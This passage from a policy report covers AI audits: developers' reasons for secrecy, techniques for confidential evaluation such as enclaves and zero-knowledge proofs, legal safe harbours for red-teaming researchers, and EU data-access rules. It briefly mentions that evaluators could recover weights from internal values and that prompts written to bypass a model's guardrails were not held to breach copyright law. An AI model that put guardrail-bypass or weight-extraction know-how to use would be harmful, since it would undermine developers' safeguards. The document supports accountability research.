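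### Trade secrets

Developers spend heavily to learn which data, designs and training methods work, and a rival that obtained this information could avoid much of that expense. Even David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates AI regulation, says secrecy brings "a large competitive advantage", according to Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*. The International Center for Law & Economics told NTIA that a company's choice of data can reveal know-how even when nobody owns the data, so requiring disclosure could have a chilling effect.

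Auditors could also leak secrets accidentally. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several AI companies may carry unwritten knowledge from one to another. But engineers who change jobs carry far more, and California voids most contracts that would stop them from joining a rival. A company can hold an auditor to stricter terms, such as limiting access to the files the task requires.

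Anthropic told NTIA that accountability requires "a willingness to share sensitive details with trusted, technically-proficient partners". So at least one leading developer accepts that trade secrets do not rule out confidential review. Trade secrets are a much better reason to keep information out of a public report than to withhold it from a confidential reviewer.

### Theft and misuse of the model

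Anyone who copies a model's weights has the core of the product and can try to remove its safeguards. An auditor can do some damage without a copy. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. If they also see activations and gradients, they might recover some of its parameters or, in the worst case, its weights. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model without safety training to help with a cyberattack.

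Giving evaluators access to a model creates a risk of leaks, which a promise not to publish does not remove. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model's weights on their own servers and recording what each evaluator does. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, but they have no data on how often evaluators leak.

The law firm DLA Piper told NTIA that a more transparent model is easier for bad actors to manipulate. That is a good reason not to publish the exact wording of an attack, but it doesn't justify withholding the fact that the attack worked.

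### Users' privacy

Real conversations show how a chatbot behaves in use better than invented ones do, but they may contain medical or financial details that users never expected a stranger to read. In NTIA's example, testing a lending system for discrimination might require personal data about loan applicants. Removing their names may not be enough, because a postcode, job and date of birth can together identify somebody.

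Researchers have ways to reduce this risk, such as collecting less data and disguising sensitive details before they store them. Auditors can also answer many questions with only totals. To check a hiring tool against the four-fifths rule for men and women, an auditor needs only the number of each who applied and the number of each the tool selected. Privacy is therefore a better reason to withhold raw records than to refuse an audit. It doesn't justify withholding a company's safety tests or the minutes of a decision to release a model, unless they contain personal data.

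### Lawsuits and legal privilege

A company that investigates itself honestly may create evidence for people who sue it. BSA, a software industry group, told NTIA that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. NTIA accepted that pressure to disclose could discourage rigorous self-examination. But it noted that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient.

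Some companies go further and have lawyers direct a review. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice, so a court generally cannot force the company to hand them over. This may lead staff to speak more openly with the lawyers. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An engineer who told the company's lawyer about a failed test may still have to testify that the test failed.

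A company that shows a privileged report to an outside auditor may lose the privilege. Even a company that trusts the auditor might therefore refuse, for fear that plaintiffs would get the report next. Lawmakers could remove this obstacle, as Congress has for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else.

The fear of lawsuits deserves less sympathy than the other reasons, since secrecy can protect a company from people it has harmed. BSA is right that compulsory publication has a real drawback, but that does not justify refusing the same assessment to an auditor bound to confidentiality.

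### Staff time

Company staff have to set up the auditor's account, answer questions and check that nothing sensitive leaks. The best-qualified people may be the engineers trying to finish the next release. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group told it that the costs were modest compared with those of development. Both could be right, because a $300,000 audit would add 0.3% to the cost of a $100 million project but 30% to the cost of a $1 million one.

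Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one staff member to coordinate the work and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. A small company may still have a fair case for a narrower audit, but the largest developers have a weaker one. The need to save staff time also does not explain why a company would withhold a test report that already exists.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored developers on 100 indicators of what they make public, from training data sources to whistleblower protections.

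| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score after 2024 exaggerates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the 2025 edition changed the indicators and made several stricter. The 2025 edition also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%.

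The scores help test the companies' reasons. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights, so fear of theft cannot explain why they disclose so little else. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM may have less to lose than a company competing to build the most capable model. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models, possibly because business customers demand this information before they buy.

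The index measures only public disclosure, so a company with a low score might still show an auditor a lot. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. An auditor with confidential access can check a company's claims, but everyone else still depends on what the auditor can publish.

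### Records that do not exist

Some information is missing because nobody wrote it down. When the index team asked developers to prepare their own reports in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They could have shared it earlier, so part of their silence was probably due to neglect rather than a firm decision to keep it secret.

Documentation also falls behind as models change. Americans for Responsible Innovation analyzed seven models and found that companies tended to reveal less about each update, a pattern it called "documentation drift". Robusto told Tech Brew that documenting everything takes a lot of time and that fast development makes it hard to keep up, though he thought secrecy also played a part.

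Other records are created but later lost. For example, OpenAI's urgent repair of its software store in July 2026 wiped the agents' first message board. A company can copy the evidence before starting such a repair. Privacy is also a reason not to keep logs, since the safest way to protect a conversation is to delete it.

NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) recommends keeping records while a system is in development or use, and for some years afterwards. DLA Piper suggested three more years, and a group of music associations wanted at least seven. Another commenter proposed keeping enough to retrain the model, including its data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). If a vendor overwrites each version of its hiring tool, an auditor cannot test the version that rejected an applicant last year.

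The audited company may also lack access to a record that exists, such as the vendor's training data in the retailer's case. Customers have the most power to demand a right to such data before they sign a contract.

### Ways to examine a secret

If the records exist, an auditor can often examine them without taking them away. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let outsiders interact with their models without giving up control of them. The paper was about releasing AI safely, but the idea also suits audits. The table compares five methods.

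| Method | What the auditor learns | What stays hidden | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on company premises | Whatever the company agrees to show, including documents and interviews | Everything outside the agreed scope | The company to produce complete, genuine records |
| Research interface | The model's outputs and permitted internal values | The full set of weights | The company to connect the real model and return its real values |
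| Remote query | The approved result of a calculation | The raw data or the weights | The company to run the calculation on the real data |
| Secure enclave | Test scores | The model from the auditor, and the test from the company | The chip maker and cloud provider not to collude, and the company to load the right model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model's score on a chosen test | The weights and internal values | The cryptography, and the company to have committed the right model |

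#### On-site work and research interfaces

Before an auditor works on site, the company screens them and issues a temporary account that opens only the agreed files. The auditor reads the files in a secure room, perhaps with an escort and without a wireless connection for personal devices, and the system logs each file they open. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such arrangements. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI shows that on-site work is practical at a frontier developer. On-site work is also the only one of the five methods that suits interviews or questions about why managers made a decision. Its weakness is that the company chooses what material to make available in the room.

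A research interface lets the auditor work remotely. The company assigns the auditor a level of permission, the auditor sends a query, and the company's server returns only the outputs and internal values allowed at that level. The research group GovAI told NTIA that these levels should depend on how far the company trusts the researcher. Ordinary interfaces already serve the largest models, but Bucknall and Trager concluded in 2023 that they were too shallow and inflexible for much outside research, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Companies could add internal values to them gradually, since each value carries its own risk of revealing the model's design. A research interface does not stop a dishonest company from replacing answers before returning them.

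#### Remote queries

In a remote query, the auditor sends the calculation to the data. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, promotes this approach as a way for auditors to answer specific questions without seeing the underlying data or weights. It could be used in the hiring case.

1. The vendor supplies fake records in the same format as the real ones.
2. The auditor writes code to compare selection rates and tests it on the fake records.
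3. The vendor reads the code and approves it.
4. The code runs on the real records, and the auditor receives only the result, such as a ratio of 0.70.

NTIA listed this kind of arrangement among the ways to make audits cheaper. But answers that are harmless on their own can expose a person when combined. If an auditor asks how many of 100 applicants the tool selected, and then asks about 99 of them, the difference reveals whether the tool selected the last one. The vendor therefore has to check each query against earlier ones. It also sees every question before answering and can refuse the awkward ones.

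#### Secure enclaves

Auditors also have information to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a safety test, those questions may end up in a model's training data, even by accident, making its later scores look better than they should. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. They therefore ran tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

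1. One party rents the machine. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties check this against software that they, or people they trust, have inspected.
3. The company uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test. Either may black out secret parts of its code, and the software stops those parts from sending anything out.
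4. Both parties approve the code. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

In 2024 OpenMined tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2, a small model with public weights, and five rows of test data, so neither side had a valuable secret at stake. The 2026 trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, and private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. A second test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in a local context. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time the technology had protected one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark from each other. Many of them work for Google, which supplied the model, or OpenMined, which supplied the software, so an independent trial would be useful.

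The method may not be expensive. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%, although an earlier experiment with smaller models, *Attestable Audits* (2025), found that enclaves doubled the cost. Companies also have their own reason to invest in enclaves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that they can protect weights from hackers who have broken into a server. However, Google's trial needed only one graphics chip, and the largest models run across many.

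Enclaves rely on secret numbers built into the chip, and if those leak, the protection fails. The company could also upload a safer model than the one it sells. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy that outsiders can verify, specifying the approved versions of the model and its standing instructions. If a developer did this for its public product, it would help an auditor check that the enclave had tested the same version. An auditor who receives only overall scores still cannot read a strange answer and follow it up, so enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation.

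#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed one for auditing language models.

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and what range of scores is acceptable.
2. The company sends a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: it hides the weights but prevents the company from changing them later.
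3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test questions.
4. The company runs the model and returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts or rejects the result.

The score could measure, for example, the difference in a model's errors on text about two groups of people. The order of the steps prevents the company from training on the questions before the test. But the company sees the questions during the test, so the auditor needs new ones next time unless an enclave keeps them secret.

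Speed is the main obstacle. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but they timed only the main operations, not a complete audit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system took about 388 seconds to prove one full run of Llama-2-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 3,120 answers needed to detect a five-point gap in a hiring tool would take one machine two weeks. That might be acceptable for an annual audit of a model this small, but frontier models are far larger. The same paper proposes a much faster method, but its proofs are larger.

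These proofs could also help catch a company that submits one model for audit and sells another. The company would commit to its weights once, and the auditor would later pick a random sample of replies to ordinary customers and demand proof that the same weights had produced them. *NanoZK* (2026) lists checking samples among its intended uses, but rules out proving every reply in a live conversation because each proof takes minutes.

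## What do independent researchers risk, and what would a safe harbour change?

On-site work, research interfaces and secure enclaves all need the company's consent. Independent researchers work without it, usually testing the public product through an ordinary customer account. To open that account, a researcher has to accept the customer contract, which may forbid the tests the study requires. If the researcher runs them anyway, the company can close the account and might be able to sue. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people from such consequences if they follow stated rules.

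### Forbidden tests and closed accounts

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its AI, such as generating hate speech or instructions for self-harm. Its terms of service make that policy part of the contract. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives distressed users dangerous advice has to ask it for some, and so breaks the same rule as a customer who means to use the advice. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited many of the methods that outsiders had used to discover flaws. (Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

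Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so nobody else can check how many accounts the companies closed or what the account holders had done. They do describe the case of one co-author, the artist Reid Southen. He and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from signing up again. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, Boucher describes a similar ban by a service he does not name in his summary of the case.

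In its terms, Midjourney also threatened users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Meta's licence for Llama 2 let the company withdraw the model from anyone who used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Terms like these could deter researchers from checking whether a model copies other people's work, because the evidence is most useful to someone who wants to sue.

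A ban also stops any other work that depends on the account. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers therefore wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Some choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, or share findings only with close contacts. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers fear losing job opportunities at the companies they test.

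These reports come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for a change in policy. They show that the fear exists but not how common it is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the group left out people who had been too worried to start research, so it may have missed those whom the rules deterred most. As a comparison from social media, they cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

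### The legal risk in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, prohibits using a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to do. It allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms violated the Act.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal trial court held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA, though the decision does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and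 his motive did not matter. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

These rulings help a researcher who has a valid account and asks forbidden questions, but they help less after a ban, because the company can then argue that it has withdrawn permission altogether.

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines such research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. A study of racial bias or bad medical advice may not fit that definition. The policy also does not stop companies from suing.

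A researcher who sends an AI agent to run tests remains responsible for them. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser can shop for users. According to the August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research law, the court held that when a user directs an agent to visit a website, the user is the one accessing it. The court left Amazon free to pursue contract claims, and a developer could bring the same kind of claim against a researcher.

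Developers have already described tests of their products as hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, arguing that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, but a university's lawyers might still worry that a developer would make the same accusation against an academic.

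#### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that a 2023 petition asked the Office to exempt research into bias in generative AI.

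The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, an official at the office, who said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgement on it.

That reasoning is better for researchers than the refusal suggests. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office made clear that several common techniques do not in themselves violate section 1201, including writing prompts to bypass a model's guardrails and opening a new account after losing the old one because of research. A researcher who does either may still be breaking a contract, and using a new account after a ban could still lead to a dispute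 under the CFAA. A broader copyright exemption would not have removed those risks.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* records a newer round, now under way. In October 2026 the office proposed to renew every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will examine further. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The office has also grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with comments due between December 2026 and March 2027. Its overview does not list the subject of every class, so it is unclear whether any covers AI research.

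### What seven companies offered in 2024

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. The models are long out of date and the policies may have changed, but the comparison shows that a suspended researcher could count on little at the time.

| Company and system | Programme giving researchers access | Gave reasons for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
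| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | No | No |

No company offered all three. The access programmes were also unreliable. Some never told applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. Much of the research focused on Llama 2 and OpenAI's models. Anyone could download Llama 2 and test it without risking the loss of an account, while OpenAI's models were widely used and the company often enforced its rules loosely.

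Some of the seven companies already had legal safe harbours, but these covered conventional security research, such as looking for a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. The change is modest evidence that public pressure can alter these policies.

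### What developers promise now

A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer yet comprehensively protected outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. A policy that IBM (2025) issued the same month shows the usual gap. It protects good-faith testing for security flaws, but someone testing an IBM model for discrimination could not be sure of being covered.

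In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that let businesses reward people for reporting flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers unintended outputs and failures of safety measures as well as security flaws. The framework is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes on its platform automatically include its older safe harbour for security research, but their owners have to opt in to the one for AI. Adopting it does not expand the list of systems that outsiders may test. A researcher therefore has to check each developer's programme to find out whether a study is protected.

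Developers now choose who gets access to the most dangerous abilities. *Policy Pulse* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI that month restricted advanced hacking abilities to people vetted under a programme called Daybreak Blue. Google offered a cybersecurity model only to "trusted defenders" and said that it was working with more than 650 partners. Neither company had published its criteria. The newsletter argues that such restrictions shut out independent researchers, who have no corporate relationship with the developer.

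*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers but could also affect researchers. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", which would give them a reason to block anything that resembles one. Someone using a model to check a system for weaknesses, with its owner's permission, may look much like an attacker.

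### How a safe harbour would decide a case

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily make two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts for it. In return, researchers would follow rules adapted from computer security.

| Part of the proposal | What it requires |
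|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour: the company's duties | Bring no claim under section 1201; treat the research as authorised under the CFAA; waive any terms that forbid it; say publicly that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues |
| Technical safe harbour: the company's duties | Do not restrict research because it harms the company's interests; have proposals reviewed independently and promptly; offer a transparent appeal; restore accounts closed in error |
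| The researcher's duties | Test only permitted systems; report flaws promptly; avoid harming users or disrupting the service; on finding private data, stop, report it and delete all copies |

A company can waive only its own legal claims. Producing certain images is a crime in some places regardless of the purpose, and Longpre and colleagues accept that only governments can protect researchers from prosecution.

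#### Who qualifies

Under this proposal, protection depends on conduct rather than credentials, so an artist who follows the rules has the same claim as a professor. Brundage and colleagues make a narrower proposal, calling on both lawmakers and developers to create "targeted" safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers who comply with established best practices. They say protection should avoid "a liability gap", which presumably means that somebody must still pay if a careless test hurts a third party. A company's promise not to sue would meet this sensible condition, because an injured user could still sue. Requiring best practices could disadvantage newcomers, though, if professional auditors write the standards with their own work in mind.

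Eligibility rules can exclude nearly all researchers. A proposed legal defence for security researchers in the UK would cover only 300 of 69,600, or about 0.4%, according to the June 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*.

The rules also have to specify whether a researcher's intentions matter, or only the results. In July 2026 Latvia's defence ministry published a draft law that would let people look for flaws in important computer systems, but would protect them only if they did not overburden the system or endanger its security. *Policy Pulse* objects that a careful researcher would lose protection if a fragile system happened to crash. It proposes instead to protect researchers who acted in good faith, and to require those who caused harm to show that they had. This seems fairer, because researchers can't control how well somebody else built the system.

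#### Approval before or after the work

Researchers could ask for approval in advance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the decision be made not by the company but by universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and data with researchers. Each organisation would choose its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse of their accounts. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research using Meta's data. Researchers would know whether they had approval before spending months on a study, but organisations responsible for misuse may turn down the riskiest projects, including some that the public most needs.

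The alternative is to let anyone start their research and to review the case only if the company suspends their account. This suits small or urgent studies, but researchers don't learn whether their work was protected until they have lost access.

#### Who hears an appeal

If a company alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, it can reject any researcher who embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues prefer an independent reviewer and want the criteria and outcomes to be public. HackerOne also does not let the company decide alone. It asks the two sides to agree and, if they cannot, to consult best practices and standards, but it names no one to settle the matter if they still disagree. It forbids the company from withdrawing protection retroactively, which matters when a finding turns out to be more damaging than expected.

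HackerOne defines a safe harbour as protection from legal action. A company could therefore adopt the template, keep its promise and still close the researcher's account.

#### When the findings can come out

Longpre and colleagues borrow the usual practice in computer security, in which the researcher reports a flaw promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. This gives the company time to repair the flaw before others exploit it, though the company may not do so. A delay makes less sense for a study of discrimination, because it protects nobody from attackers and leaves applicants exposed to a faulty tool. A safe harbour could reasonably set a shorter period for flaws that outsiders cannot exploit. Any such period has to end on a fixed date, or a company could delay a damaging report indefinitely by saying that repairs were still in progress.

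### A study cut short

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot gives unsafe dieting advice to teenagers more often than to adults. She plans to hold 1,000 conversations posing as invented adults and 1,000 posing as invented teenagers, and to count the unsafe answers. The usage policy forbids users from seeking such advice. She finishes the adult conversations and 200 of the teenage ones before the company's automated monitoring suspends her account.

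So far, 10% of the answers to adults and 14% of those to teenagers have been unsafe. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5.2 percentage points, so the four-point gap could be due to chance. With all 1,000 teenage conversations and the same rates, the margin would have been about 2.8 points and the gap would have been statistically significant.

Without protection, a researcher who loses her account may get no explanation and have nowhere to appeal. If she opens another account, she may break the terms again. The company may also update the model before she finds a way to continue, and then she cannot safely combine her old results with new ones. She can publish a finding that proves little or abandon the study. Her university's lawyers may prefer that she abandon it, because nobody has promised not to sue.

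With both safe harbours, the case might go as follows.

1. Before she starts, she writes down her questions and limits and registers the plan with an independent reviewer.
2. When the company suspends her account, she appeals and sends the reviewer her plan and a log of every conversation.
3. The reviewer checks that she tested only permitted systems, used no real person's data and did not disrupt the service.
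4. The company restores the account, and she completes the remaining 800 conversations.
5. She reports the result to the company, waits for the agreed period and publishes.

If her log showed that she had come across another customer's conversations and kept copies, she would lose the appeal. A legal safe harbour alone would let her publish without fear of a lawsuit from the company, but she would still have only 200 teenage conversations. With only a technical safe harbour, she could finish the study but might still be afraid to release it.

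The speed of the appeal matters too. If it takes two months and the company replaces the model after one, a researcher who wins the appeal still can't finish her study of that model. A useful safe harbour would therefore set a deadline for decisions and, where possible, keep the tested version available until the appeal ends.

### Misuse, vetting and missing data

A claim of good faith would not be enough to earn protection under a legal safe harbour, so companies have little reason to worry that it would shield people who misuse a model and then claim to be researchers. A criminal who used a chatbot to plan a fraud, for example, would have to explain why they never reported a flaw and why there was a victim. Longpre and colleagues conclude that malicious users would face the same legal deterrent as before.

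The objection has more force against a technical safe harbour. A company must decide whether to interrupt a conversation before it knows the user's purpose, and it cannot take back instructions for an attack by suing afterwards. Models have also become more dangerous since 2024. *Policy Pulse* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its hacking abilities, the first model to reach that level on the company's own scale. It is reasonable to require advance approval for tests that could produce a working weapon or cyberattack, and to keep those accounts suspended during an appeal. The same caution is hard to justify for a study of dieting advice or hiring, where an unsafe answer sent only to the researcher hurts nobody.

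Vetting raises the opposite worry, that a company deciding who counts as a researcher can favour people who are unlikely to criticise it. Even a fair company will find it easier to approve applicants it already knows. Outside reviewers reduce this problem, but Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could choose only a few friendly partners. They suggest letting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource help select the partners. Publishing the number of applications, the refusals and the reasons for them would also help, because outsiders could see whether critics were refused more often.

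Even a well-run safe harbour gives researchers no right to see a company's records. The researcher with the dieting study could keep asking the model questions, but she would need those records to find out how many real teenagers received unsafe advice, or whether the company already knew. Longpre and colleagues present safe harbours as a minimum, on which companies could build earlier or deeper access. That minimum may be nearly enough for a study that needs only the model's outputs, but not for one about real users or the company's decisions.

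## What happens when researchers gain a legal right to data?

The researcher studying dieting advice had no way to make the chatbot's developer hand over records of real conversations. Article 40 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to outside researchers who study certain risks. The law is a useful test case for AI audits because AI systems rank and recommend much of what these services show, and because ChatGPT joined the list of covered services in August 2026.

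### Access that companies could withdraw

Before the Act, researchers depended on what platforms chose to offer or tolerate. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that the project collected data without permission and citing its privacy commitments to the US Federal Trade Commission. A commission official replied that those commitments allowed for good-faith research in the public interest.

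Platforms also restricted or closed their own research tools. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, illustrates the loss with Meta's agreement in August 2026, subject to a court's approval, to new protections for American teenagers, such as default time limits. Outsiders will need data from Meta to find out whether the protections work.

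### Two routes to the data

Article 40 gives researchers one route to public data and another to data that only the company can see. The rules below come from *Researchers’ access to data*, by the Romanian regulator ANCOM, and *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can request | Data already visible on the service, such as public posts | Data the company holds, if the study needs it |
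| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers who belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |

Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The regulator in the second route is a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that each member state appoints to apply the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for requesting internal data, which has these main steps.

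1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. A study of three platforms needs three applications.
2. The coordinator in the platform's country decides whether the researcher meets seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data they request, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
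3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on either of two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose another way to meet the researcher's need. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
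5. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation.
6. The researcher studies the data under security conditions that the coordinator sets. For sensitive records, this can mean working in a secure computing environment without receiving a copy.

Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) say in *Time To Deliver* that the whole procedure can take up to 175 working days, or about eight months.

Researchers with this right are in a stronger position than invited evaluators. OpenAI could decide which transcripts METR and Redwood saw, while a platform under Article 40 has to persuade a regulator that its objection fits one of two grounds. However, a company that deletes its records can truthfully use the first ground, that it does not have the data.

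### The first year of applications

Researchers' right to internal data should have taken effect in February 2024, but they had to wait another 20 months for the detailed rules, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated systems, had filed a request about chatbots on the original date, hoping to study them before that year's European elections.

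The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that coordinators had still not approved any application, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). More than ten months after the right to internal data took effect, it had therefore produced no data and no studies.

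Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) seem to contradict this in a report from the same month, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, where they wrote that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google. But AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only an application, which it made in October 2025. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above the links. Only Google can count them. If people stop at the summaries, news sites lose the visits that pay for their reporting.

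#### A refusal in detail

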